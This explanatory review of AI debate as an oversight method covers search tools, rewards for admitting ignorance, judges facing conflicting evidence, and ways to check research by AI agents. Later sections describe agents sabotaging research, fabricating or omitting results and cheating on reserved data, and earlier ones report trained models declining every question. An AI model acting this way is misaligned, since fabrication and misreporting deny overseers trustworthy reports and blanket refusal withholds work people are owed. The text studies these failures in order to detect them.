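Discussion improved the results when everyone could search, but removing search hurt them more than removing discussion did. The result may not carry over to the debate game, because no judge rewarded one side for winning.

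Search may not help much when people trust the AI they are checking. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always, then showed them long answers from it and let them research the answers online. One group also received advice from GPT-4 on how to research its claims. In both groups, people became more confident in the answers after doing research, even when the answers were wrong. The advice brought no overall benefit. The study did not include an opponent, who might have pointed people towards evidence against the answers.

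### A dispute about a passport, step by step

Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, describe a fact-checking system in which two models use different search tools. One searches a stored collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. An invented dispute shows how it works:

1. The claim is that the expedited passport service takes two weeks.
2. Alice searches the stored collection for "expedited passport time", and Bob searches the web. Each receives the three closest matches.
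3. Alice finds an article that gives two weeks and answers that the evidence supports the claim. Bob finds a recent news report that gives four weeks and answers that the evidence refutes it.
4. Each reads the other's answer and writes a new query. Bob looks for an official source and finds a notice from the passport office that the service has taken four weeks since 1 November. Bob also points out that Alice's article is two years old.
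5. If Alice accepts the notice, they agree that the claim is false and the dispute can end. If they still disagree after three rounds, a third model reads the exchange and the search results. It can decide that the claim is true, that it is false, or that there is not enough information.

In the debate game, Alice would have to keep defending her answer of two weeks. The judge would then decide whether the passport office's notice is genuine and more recent than the article. Anyone with web access can check both. The notice still would not show how long this traveller's passport will take.

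The system also checks each answer automatically by breaking it into separate statements and calculating the share that the search results support. The dispute can end early only if this share is above 0.7. If Alice makes four statements and her documents support three, she scores 0.75 and passes. An answer based on an outdated article can also pass, because the article can support every statement in it.

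Jeong and colleagues tested the system on 200 claims from each of four collections. Using GPT-4o-mini, it labelled 71.0 per cent of the claims correctly on average, compared with 44.0 per cent for a single model that could search the stored collection. That comparison exaggerates the benefit of discussion, because the single model had one tool and the pair had two. When both models in a pair searched the stored collection, the average was about 63 per cent. The single model did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini with no tools, which suggests that it used its search results poorly.

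Letting the models rewrite their queries after reading each other's answers raised accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points on any collection. Each collection has only 200 claims, so differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

### When a tool computes the answer

A calculator or a program can settle a claim if everyone accepts the inputs. If the airline's records show that 96 of its last 120 Friday flights left on time, the on-time rate is 80 per cent, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The debaters may still disagree about whether the records are complete or whether Friday flights are the right ones to count.

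Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave a calculator to some of their debaters but not to the judge. The task was 100 school mathematics problems. They argue that accuracy is a poor way to compare methods of supervision, because a judge who believed everything a mostly truthful model said would score very well without supervising it at all. They propose measuring how much better an AI does by telling the truth:

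log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability the judge gives to the right answer when the AI argues for it, and p(false) is the probability the judge gives to the wrong answer when the AI argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. An AI that persuades the judge equally well of either answer scores zero.

Debate gave the truth a larger advantage than the other methods they tested, including consultancy. But their averages combine models with and without the calculator, so we can't tell from them how much the calculator contributed. There is even less evidence about code. Kenton and colleagues left code execution to future work, and the May 2026 study did not compare debaters who could run programs with a single model that could also run them.

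Running a program can also give a misleading result if the tests don't match the task's instructions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes this problem in BigCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks with automatic tests. While preparing their experiments, the researchers held debates about these tasks, which exposed some where a program could follow the written instructions and still fail the tests. The researchers then produced a corrected collection.

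Repeating a faulty test does not help, because it will give the same result every time. If three models run it, their results may look like independent evidence, but together they are only one piece of evidence. The choice of test matters too. Suppose Alice writes a program to sort names and tests it only on lists with no repeated names. Every test may pass even though the program deletes duplicates. If Bob can choose some of the lists, he has a reason to include a repeated name.

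### When a search finds somebody else's record

A search engine usually finds what somebody has written about a fact, so the judge has to trust whoever wrote it as well as the search engine. For example, the passport office may have published the wrong date, or a news site may have misread the notice.

Researchers can separate errors in finding evidence from errors in assessing it. *Debating Truth* (2025) describes an experiment that does this with claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Models assess the claims with evidence that people collected, and again with evidence that a program retrieved, which may be irrelevant or misleading. If a model does well with the human-collected evidence but badly with the retrieved evidence, the search is the likely cause of the extra errors.

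Several pages that agree may all depend on one source. Suppose a claim is initially as likely to be true as false, and each page has an 80 per cent chance of being right. One page that supports the claim makes it four times as likely to be true as false. Five independent pages would make it 4⁵, or 1,024, times as likely. If four of the pages copied the fifth, the figure remains four. The judge cannot tell these cases apart by counting pages, but an opponent can trace the copies to the original.

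The results from Jeong and colleagues fit this concern. Pairs that used the same search tool averaged about 63 per cent, eight points less than pairs with different tools. The researchers suggest that models with the same tool tend to find overlapping documents. Different tools can still lead to the same mistake, for example if a web search finds a mistaken news report and a Wikipedia article cites it.

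The person who chooses the queries can also mislead the judge. If each query has a one-in-ten chance of finding a page that wrongly supports Alice, and the chances are independent, 20 queries give her an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If she shows the judge only that page, the judge will not know about the other 19 searches. The wording of a query can also bias the results, because a search for "passport arrived in two weeks" will tend to find people whose passports arrived that quickly.

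A complete log of queries would show the judge how many attempts Alice made. Bob can also search for evidence against her. In the research by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-4 advised people on how to check its own answers. Even if such advice is well meant, a model that overlooked a problem when it wrote an answer may overlook it again when it plans how to check that answer.

### When there is no record to find

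Each search tool in *Tool-MAD* returns the three closest matches, however poor they are. If nobody has tested two sun creams in sea water, a search might still return a list of ingredients, a test in fresh water and an advertisement. Debaters can build a plausible case from these documents, and their statements may match them perfectly. The judge has to notice that none of the documents reports the result in question.

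More searching can improve an indirect argument. The test in fresh water might show that one cream washes off much faster, which would be a reason to expect the same in the sea. But a failed search does not prove that nobody has tested the creams in the sea, since the result may be unpublished or in a language the search missed.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions, for which neither the judge nor the debaters had access to a correct answer. Models argued more persuasively when they agreed with the position they were defending. A search can supply facts and other people's opinions for such a debate, but the researchers have no correct answer to check the verdict against.

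## Whether debaters and judges admit that the evidence is insufficient

If nobody has tested two sun creams in sea water, a debate about which lasts longer there should end with the verdict that the answer is unknown. This requires a debater who has a reason to say so and a judge who is able and willing to agree.

### Defending an admission of ignorance

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that judges should reward debaters who admit ignorance, but only if they can successfully argue that the question cannot be answered. Without this reward, questions that are too hard for debate might produce wrong answers that nobody could tell apart from true ones. In the holiday debate, Alice could say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob could challenge her by naming an advantage of Bali. Alice would then have to name an advantage of Alaska that the traveller finds impossible to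 weigh against it, and Bob would win if she couldn't.

The earlier example of a game too long to settle in 100 moves also works with two moves. Suppose Alice wants a high final score and Bob wants a low one. Bob says the score will be at most 4 with perfect play. Alice says the debate is too short to tell, because each player gets only one move. They play to find out who is right, and Alice goes first.

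- In one game, Bob can always reply in a way that ends the game with a score of 4 or less. He has proved his claim, so Alice's admission of ignorance fails.
- In another game, Alice has an opening move that leaves Bob with two options. He can end the game at 10, which contradicts his claim, or continue to a position where Alice needs another move. Her admission succeeds. With that extra move she would reach a score of 5, so Bob's claim is false, but nobody can show this in two moves.

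To justify her admission, Alice has to force a long game. Showing that long games are possible is not enough. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, although mathematicians have constructed artificial ones with more than 10⁴⁷.

In these games the rules determine the answer, and the only obstacle to reaching it is the length of the debate. It is harder to argue about whether a fact is missing. If Alice says that nobody knows which sun cream lasts longer, Bob can defeat her by producing a test in sea water. If he produces nothing, her admission is only as reliable as his search. Prover-estimator debate can also leave a question unanswered, but it does so because an argument is fragile, without anyone having to show that a fact is missing.

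Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Developers would notice this, because debaters would keep admitting ignorance. In the opposite failure, a debater answers confidently when she should admit ignorance, and her opponent cannot win by pointing this out. Developers might not notice this failure, because her answer would look like any other winning answer.

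Debaters can also admit partial ignorance by stating how confident they are in each point. Irving and colleagues suggest this for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence. The opponent could then attack a weak point only if the debater had overstated it. They say this needs testing, because people often find such arguments hard to judge.

### Paying a fixed amount for "not known"

A simpler approach is to give debaters a fixed reward for admitting ignorance. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and "not known" scores r. A debater that is 60 per cent sure can expect to score 0.6 by answering, so it should answer if r is 0.5 and decline if r is 0.7. In general, it should answer whenever its confidence is above r.

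If r, the reward for declining to answer, is close to 0, a debater earns more on average by guessing than by admitting ignorance. When r is 0.05, even a debater who is only 10 per cent sure will answer. On a yes-or-no question, a random guess earns 0.5 on average, so a debater has no reason to decline when r is below 0.5. If r is close to 1, debaters withhold answers that people could have used. When r is 0.99, even a debater who is 98 per cent sure will decline.

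The debater's confidence must also match how often it is right. A debater that is 90 per cent confident but right only 60 per cent of the time will answer when r is 0.7, and will earn less on average than it would by declining.

A fixed reward for declining to answer is the same whether the answer is impossible to find or the debater hasn't looked for it. Alice could get 0.7 for saying that nobody knows how long the expedited passport service takes. If she had to defend this claim, Bob could quote the passport office and win. Two debaters could also agree to decline, since they would get 1.4 in total, compared with 1 if they gave opposite answers and one was right. Irving and colleagues' proposal avoids this because when one debater's admission succeeds, the other loses.

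Researchers have used fixed rewards to train models without an opponent. A common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", which is equivalent to setting r at 0.5. *TIAR* (2026) points out that under this scheme the model should decline to answer whenever its chance of being right is below 50 per cent, however hard the questions are. It proposes a larger reward for declining when most of the model's attempts at a question fail, and a smaller one when most succeed.

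Training does not always produce the behaviour this arithmetic predicts. According to *KARL* (2026), models trained with the 1, 0, −1 scheme often end up declining every question. The training method compares several responses to the same question and strengthens the better ones. Once every response is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, so the model stops learning. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this kind of collapse.

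*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports results for separate models trained with different rewards for abstaining. On the scale of the invented example, the rewards (r) were 0, 0.05, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. At 0 the models answered nearly every question. At 0.05 they answered far fewer, but larger rewards made little further difference, so developers could not use the reward to choose how cautious a model should be.

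### Judges who choose a side when the evidence is mixed

Even if a debater admits ignorance, the judge may have no suitable verdict to give. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the judge could rule that both debaters were wrong, but could not rule that the answer was unknown.

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested, without debaters, whether AI judges say that evidence conflicts or is insufficient when they have those options. Each judge read a claim with a set of evidence and could decide that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Human fact-checkers had gathered the evidence, so no judge missed evidence for the other side because of a poor search.

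The main measure is how often a judge chose "supports" or "refutes" for the 150 claims the collection labels as conflicting. Xu calls this error cherry-pick override. The table also shows how often judges chose a side on the 35 claims with insufficient evidence. The last column comes from a separate test in which judges listed the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. It shows how many of their "supports" or "refutes" verdicts on conflicting claims went against evidence they had listed.

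| Judge | Chose a side, conflicting evidence | Chose a side, insufficient evidence | Conflicting evidence, neutral instructions | Had listed counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 63.3% | 18 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 64.4% | 23 of 33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 63.1% | 27 of 58 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 59.3% | 13 of 37 |

The main instructions strongly encouraged the "conflicting" verdict. They described four situations in which judges should use it, told them not to label such cases "refutes", and gave three worked examples. With neutral instructions that only named and briefly explained the four verdicts, every judge chose a side on about 60 per cent of the conflicting claims.

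Listing the evidence first helped three of the four judges, but Mistral Small 4 did not improve. GPT-5.6 Terra's error rate fell from 29.3 to 18.0 per cent, though its rate of false "conflicting" verdicts on claims with one-sided evidence rose from 9 to 20 per cent.

Judges that chose a side on conflicting claims could often identify the evidence against their verdict. Xu asked them separately whether the same evidence contained both support and refutation, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had chosen a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. They answered yes for only 7.5 and 11.6 per cent, respectively, of the one-sided claims they had judged correctly. For the other two models, the question did not pass Xu's check that it measured what it was meant to.

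This is a problem for debate because one of an opponent's main tasks is to show the judge counter-evidence, and these judges already had it. An opponent could still explain why the counter-evidence matters, but Xu did not test this.

Using several judges did not solve the problem. A panel of three older models chose a side on 18.7 per cent of the conflicting claims. In nearly half of those cases, one member had declined to choose a side and the other two had outvoted it. When Xu let any one member's "conflicting" vote decide the verdict, the panel recognised 89 per cent of the conflicts instead of 77, but its accuracy on one-sided claims fell from 78 to 67 per cent. Requiring high confidence did not work well either, because the panel's average confidence was 90 per cent when it wrongly chose a side and 93 per cent when it was right to choose one.

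All these figures depend on the collection's labels, which are open to dispute. For example, the collection gives the label "conflicting" to the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refutes this for healthy people, with a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The panel rejected the claim with 96 per cent confidence, and many readers would too. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims for Xu to see which should keep a "conflicting" verdict. One picked three and the other picked two, with none in common. The study therefore shows that judges depart from the labels, but the true rate of unjustified verdicts may be quite different.

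Xu repeated the test on 100 conflicting claims made by combining opposing passages from Wikipedia. Judges chose a side on 24 to 38 per cent of them. Some of the opposing passages are probably older and newer statements of the same fact, and in those cases choosing the newer one would be correct.

Developers can also overrule the judge with a program. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), the judge has to assess each passage as well as the claim. If it finds passages both for and against the claim but still chooses a side, the program changes the verdict to "not enough information". This would help only when the judge recognises the counter-evidence, and a single weak passage could overturn a well-supported verdict.

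### What happens when models debate unanswerable questions

The debate experiments described below show whether hearing both sides makes a model more or less willing to say that it doesn't know. They don't directly test the 2018 proposal, because no debater in them could win by defending an admission of ignorance.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, compared ways of getting models to decline unanswerable questions, including a form of debate in which models argue for answers assigned in advance. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined, first alone and then with debate.

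| Questions | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral-NeMo 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known unknowns (KUQ) | 81.2 → 77.4 | 74.4 → 65.4 | 69.0 → 58.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 47.6 → 44.0 | 41.7 → 36.9 | 29.8 → 10.7 |
| Fact-checked claims (AVeriTeC) | 27.6 → 37.2 | 42.3 → 30.1 | 17.3 → 20.5 |
| Academic subjects (AbstainQA) | 42.0 → 58.4 | 31.0 → 37.6 | 9.6 → 9.6 |

Debate made models less likely to decline to answer in seven of the twelve comparisons, including all six on known unknowns and common misconceptions. With a collaborative method that also used several models, they correctly declined more often in all twelve. This suggests that assigning answers to the debaters may be part of the problem, although the two methods differ in other ways too. However, the collaborative method lowered Llama's accuracy on answerable TruthfulQA questions from 68.9 to 51.4 per cent.

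In *Debating Truth*, two models argued for and against a claim, and a third judged the debate and could decide that the evidence was insufficient or conflicting. In one case, a single model rejected the claim that an Australian state premier had sold water rights to China, even though it had only indirect evidence. After a debate, the judge found that both sides were relying on inference and correctly chose "not enough evidence".

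But the judge also gave such verdicts when the evidence did settle the claim. Its rate of false "not enough evidence" verdicts was 9.4 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for a single model. For false "conflicting" verdicts, the rates were 26.2 and 12.6 per cent. The researchers suggest that the judge was trying to agree with both debaters. Training it on debates with known verdicts reduced the two rates to 2.0 and 1.5 per cent. A judge that never gave either verdict would score zero on this measure, so the lower rates do not show that the judge became better at recognising insufficient evidence.

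A checker with no answer of its own to defend can do much more to increase how often a system declines to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) took questions about images and documents and made about half of them unanswerable, for example by hiding a page or adding a contradictory caption. One model answered each question, and another could approve the answer or replace it with "I don't know".

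On the document questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly declined 17.0 per cent of the unanswerable ones by itself and 85.2 per cent with a checker, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 67.3 to 46.2 per cent with the checker. Letting the two models exchange up to three rounds did not improve the overall balance between declining and accuracy. Much of the benefit was available without a second model. When a stronger instruction warned the single model about the consequences of wrong answers, it correctly declined 71.2 per cent of the unanswerable questions, with 64.6 per cent accuracy on the answerable ones.

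Without a checker, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to answer 86.4 per cent of the document questions when the evidence was missing, but only 37.6 per cent when the document contradicted itself. Xu's judges did not consistently show this pattern. On the claims made from Wikipedia passages, three of the four chose a side more often when the evidence was insufficient than when it was conflicting.

Some evidence suggests that debate reduces overconfidence in human judges. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people were too confident overall, but their stated confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate than after a consultancy. Their Brier score, the average squared error of their stated probabilities, was 0.231 after a debate, only slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50 per cent. Every claim had an answer, so the experiment could not test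 whether people would recognise a question that had none.

Debaters may become more confident as they argue. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9 to 83.3 per cent, although the two sides' chances should average 50 per cent. By the end of 61.7 per cent of the debates, both sides gave themselves at least a 75 per cent chance. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was 50 per cent, their average estimate rose to 57.1 per cent.

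These figures measure confidence in winning, which can differ from confidence in being right. But a debater that expects to win has little reason to admit ignorance. If a win scored 1 point and an admission of ignorance scored 0.8, the average debater would have chosen to admit ignorance after its opening speech but not after its last.

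## Research questions that need a new experiment

If a debate about two sun creams ends with the verdict that nobody knows which works better, someone can still test both at the beach. Debaters could help choose a good test beforehand and look for mistakes in the report afterwards, though both jobs are harder than they look.

### Judging research that nobody has done yet

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well AI models judge AI safety research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then revised their scores after discussing them in pairs. The test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a strongly confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other, and the model has to pick the one that researcher preferred.

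The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose correctly 60 per cent of the time. The other models scored between about 41 per cent and the high fifties. With so few pairs, those scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that human researchers would score 77 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

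These scores measure agreement with experts. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have been right. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and pointed out that the models could not search the web.

The researchers often disagreed with each other too. Before the discussions, two researchers who had scored the same proposals agreed on the better one 53 per cent of the time, little more than chance. After the discussions, those who had not talked to each other agreed 49 per cent of the time. Agreement rose only for judgments made with strong confidence, from 59 to 68 per cent. The estimate of 77 per cent is higher because the test keeps only the pairs with a large difference in scores.

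Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17 per cent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one did not know about relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both within minutes. But in 23 per cent of cases the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. They could explain their expectations, but somebody would have to try the technique to find out who was right.

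Other tests of research judgement also don't involve running the experiments. *SoundnessBench* (2026) pairs 1,099 hypotheses with proposed experiments and labels them using soundness scores from reviewers at a machine learning conference. On a subset that experts judged again, Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, recognised all the sound proposals but only 5.4 per cent of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6 per cent of the unsound proposals and 74.4 per cent of the sound ones. *TastyBench* (2025) tests whether models can predict how useful an approach will be, as measured by how quickly a paper gathers citations. Citations show what other researchers found useful, which is closer to a result than a first impression is, but they are also affected by fashion.

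### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

A few studies compare predictions with results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways to get past a model's safety training, and asked human experts and language models which idea had scored better in experiments. On ideas about language processing, 25 experts were right 48.9 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A version of GPT-4.1 that had trained on 6,000 such pairs and could look up earlier papers was right 64.4 per cent of the time. It reached 77 per cent on the full test, which covered more subjects, and 63.6 per cent on unpublished ideas. OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, did not have this training and did no better than guessing.

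Models did better still in neuroscience. Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, gave models and human experts two versions of a study's summary, one with the real findings and one with altered ones. The models picked the real version 81.4 per cent of the time and the experts 63.4 per cent. Published studies are a favourable sample, though, because researchers often don't publish experiments that fail.

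Past results contain patterns that help predict new ones, and a model can learn patterns that experts have missed. The model may not be able to defend these patterns in a debate, because they may have no deductive argument behind them. A judge who trusted the model's predictions on unpublished ideas would be wrong more than a third of the time. The predictions are accurate enough to help decide which idea to test first, but not to replace the test.

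Trying an idea can also change what people think of it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea to carry out, written by either a human expert or an AI model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on it. Reviewers then scored the finished projects, and the AI ideas' scores fell further from their initial level than the human ideas' scores did. On several measures, the human ideas started behind and finished ahead. These scores were still opinions, but the reviewers now had results to look at.

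### Fifteen hours of argument about the origin of COVID-19

Some disputes have to proceed without a new experiment. Rootclaim, a company founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, estimates the probability of disputed claims using Bayes' rule. The company had concluded that the virus behind COVID-19 probably escaped from a laboratory, and offered to bet $100,000 on this against anyone willing to debate it. Peter Miller, who thought the virus had passed naturally from animals to people, accepted and staked the same amount.

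The two sides agreed on two judges with scientific training. They debated for about 15 hours across three video sessions, and the judges could ask questions and read written material. In February 2024 both judges decided that a natural origin was more likely, and Miller won the money.

Miller's main evidence was that many of the first known patients had worked at or lived near the Huanan market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Rootclaim pointed out that a leading laboratory that studies bat coronaviruses is in the same city. It also cited a feature of the virus that helps it enter human cells, and a 2018 grant proposal that discussed inserting such features. Miller replied that the proposal never received funding and that the feature did not look engineered. Each side had to answer the other's best evidence in front of judges who had time to follow the details, which is much of what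 debate is supposed to achieve.

Neither side could produce the most useful evidence. The authorities closed the market on 1 January 2020, and the live animals under most suspicion were gone before anyone tested them, so the debaters could only argue about what the remaining facts implied. For example, the cluster of cases at the market would be weaker evidence if doctors had looked for patients with a link to it, and the debaters disagreed about how much weaker.

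Such disagreements multiply, just as support from independent sources does. If two people differ by a factor of ten on each of eight independent pieces of evidence, always in the same direction, their final odds differ by a factor of 100 million. Scott Alexander's account of the debate, *Practically-A-Book Review* (2024), lists estimates from six people, including the debaters and the judges. The highest and lowest differed by 23 orders of magnitude, although all six had considered largely the same facts.

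After losing the 15-hour debate, Rootclaim kept its conclusion and blamed the format. Official bodies also disagree. In January 2025 the CIA said with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely. In June 2025 a World Health Organization scientific advisory group said that most of the available evidence supported an animal origin, but that it could not rule out a laboratory leak. More debate would not supply the data that the group had requested from China and not received: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about safety at the city's laboratories.

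### Rivals who agreed on the tests first

Supporters of two theories of consciousness argued about the evidence before anyone had collected it. Integrated information theory explains consciousness by how the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expect to find consciousness mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, with a central role for areas at the front.

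Leading supporters of each theory worked with neutral researchers to write down where the theories' predictions differed. The neutral teams then ran the experiment and, as the Cogitate Consortium, published it in *Nature* in 2025 as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. They showed 256 people clear pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and measured brain activity in three ways, one of which used electrodes that patients already had in their brains for medical reasons.

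| What the researchers measured | Prediction from integrated information theory | Prediction from workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what the person sees | The back of the brain is enough | The front also carries this information | Both areas carried information, but the front carried only some of it |
| How activity changes over time | It lasts at the back for as long as the picture is visible | The front responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears | Activity at the back lasted, and the second response at the front was mostly missing |
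| Which areas act in step | Areas at the back do so for as long as the picture is visible | The front and the visual areas do so briefly | Areas at the back did not stay in step, while the front and some visual areas did act in step |

Both theories passed some tests and failed others, and their supporters disagreed about how much the failures mattered. Supporters of integrated information theory could say that the electrodes covered too little of the brain to detect synchronized activity between areas. Supporters of workspace theory could say that people may have stopped paying attention to a picture before it disappeared, and so never consciously noticed it disappear.

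Critics also questioned whether the experiment had tested the theories. After the researchers presented early results in 2023, 124 scholars signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. One of their complaints was that the predictions did not follow from the theory's central ideas. If they are right, a successful prediction about the back of the brain is little evidence about the rest of the theory.

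The COVID-19 debate produced a clear verdict and a better account of the existing evidence, but no new facts. Rivals' arguments about where to look helped the Cogitate experiment find that the second response at the front of the brain was mostly missing, though the experiment produced no winner. The leading advocates did not change sides in either case.

It helps to state predictions as numbers before the experiment, so that neither debater can adjust them to fit the result. Suppose Alice says that her theory gives a 90 per cent chance of a second response, while Bob's theory gives 30 per cent. If no response appears, that result was seven times as likely under Bob's theory (70 per cent) as under Alice's (10 per cent). If Alice can say afterwards that her theory gave only a 50 per cent chance of a response, the result becomes only 1.4 times as likely under Bob's theory as under hers. A judge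 could require both debaters to commit to their figures and defend them before anybody pays for the experiment.

### AI systems that learn from their own experiments

AI models can now choose experiments well if they see each result before choosing the next experiment. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and sends back a report, which the first model uses to choose the next experiment. This repeats until the first model has used 40 hours on one powerful AI chip or 120 hours have passed.

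At least two human experts worked on each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt was the standard. If the expert took 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the expert's chip time. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although their final scores have improved much more slowly.

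This is consistent with the poor results on *TASTE*. A model that guesses wrong about an experiment in *TasteVal* gets the result within hours and can try something else, while a model judging a written proposal gets no such correction. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with fast feedback and a score that a program can calculate. Many questions in safety research have neither, especially those about how future AI systems will behave.

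The design also bears on debate because a separate program, not the model under test, scores the model's work, using data that the model never sees. Another AI model then checks the records for cheating, and people confirm what it finds. A third of the invalid entries had used data for training that the rules reserved for checking, though the newest models' final entries contained no such violations. Without the separate program and the records, a reader would have to rely on what the model said about its own work.

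### A research paper from a sealed data centre

In their safety case sketch from the UK AI Security Institute, Buhl and colleagues would let an AI agent run experiments in an offline data centre and write the report. Staff send the agent a question, and it can use the computers as it likes for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it might do work that would take a person one or two weeks. The agent sends back something like a research paper, and staff then reset the data centre so that the agent cannot prepare anything for its next task.

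Buhl and colleagues examine the danger of sabotage by the agent, which might invent data, design an experiment to mislead, or put false claims or faulty code in the paper. They propose two uses of debate against this. The first is to debate the agent's actions while it works, such as whether an action is the right next step, and use the results to train it further. The second is to have a version of the model trained as a checker debate whether the finished paper contains untrue claims. The checker holds this debate several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time.

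Repeating a debate helps when each debate has an independent chance of finding the problem. If each one misses a certain kind of flaw 30 per cent of the time, five debates will all miss it in only about one in 400 papers with that flaw. But if the agent has invented a plausible number and the debaters have only the paper, the number may pass all five debates for the same reason, so repetition adds nothing, as with the hidden coin.

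Debaters can still find many faults by reading. Suppose a paper reports that 37 per cent of 20 models failed a test. A debater can point out that seven failures would be 35 per cent and eight would be 40, so the figure must be wrong. A debater can also object that 20 models are too few, or that the test does not measure what the paper is about. But if the paper reports seven failures and the agent never ran the test, debaters cannot discover this by reading.

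The judge needs evidence beyond the agent's account to check that an experiment took place. The data centre could log every program the agent runs and every output, in a form the agent cannot change. If the agent never ran the experiment, Bob could then point to its absence from the log. He could also read the code and show that a program did something different from what the paper describes. This is one reason to debate the agent's actions as well as its paper. Another, from Buhl and colleagues, is that a paper may mislead even if every statement in it is true.

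A log also helps reveal omissions, a milder problem than fabrication. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than an earlier model to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. If an agent runs an experiment ten times and reports only the one success, the other nine attempts appear only in the log, as a debater's unreported searches would.

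### Repeating a random sample

The most direct check on a reported result is to repeat the experiment. Repeating everything would cost as much as doing the research again, so staff could repeat a random sample. In an invented example, a paper reports 200 results and the agent has fabricated 20 of them. Staff give each result a one in ten chance of a rerun. Each fabricated result escapes with a probability of 0.9, so all 20 escape with a probability of

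0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

and the staff catch at least one about 88 per cent of the time. One is enough, because they can then reject the paper or repeat much more of it. The table shows how the chance depends on the number of fabricated results.

| Fabricated results | Chance of catching at least one with 10% reruns | With 30% reruns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% |
| 20 | 88% | 99.9% |

Random reruns therefore work well against widespread fabrication but poorly against a single false result. The agent also must not know in advance which results the staff will repeat. If the paper's main conclusion depends on one result, the staff should repeat it even if it isn't randomly selected. Bob, as the opponent, can help by identifying the result that matters most or the one that looks least plausible, and the debate can end with a leaf claim about what a rerun will show. The judge then runs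 the experiment instead of deciding which debater sounds more convincing.

The arithmetic holds only if a rerun always exposes a fabricated result and never contradicts an honest one. An agent that understands the subject may invent a number close to the real one. If reruns miss half of its fabricated results, the chance of catching at least one of the 20 falls from 88 to 64 per cent. The missed ones do less harm because they are roughly correct, but the agent still had no evidence for them.

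Honest results can also fail to repeat, because experiments involve chance. If one honest result in 50 fails, a completely honest paper with 20 reruns has a one in three chance of at least one failure. Anyone who treated each failure as proof of sabotage would soon distrust an honest agent. Staff need to decide in advance how large a difference counts as a failure, and repeat a doubtful result several times before drawing a conclusion.

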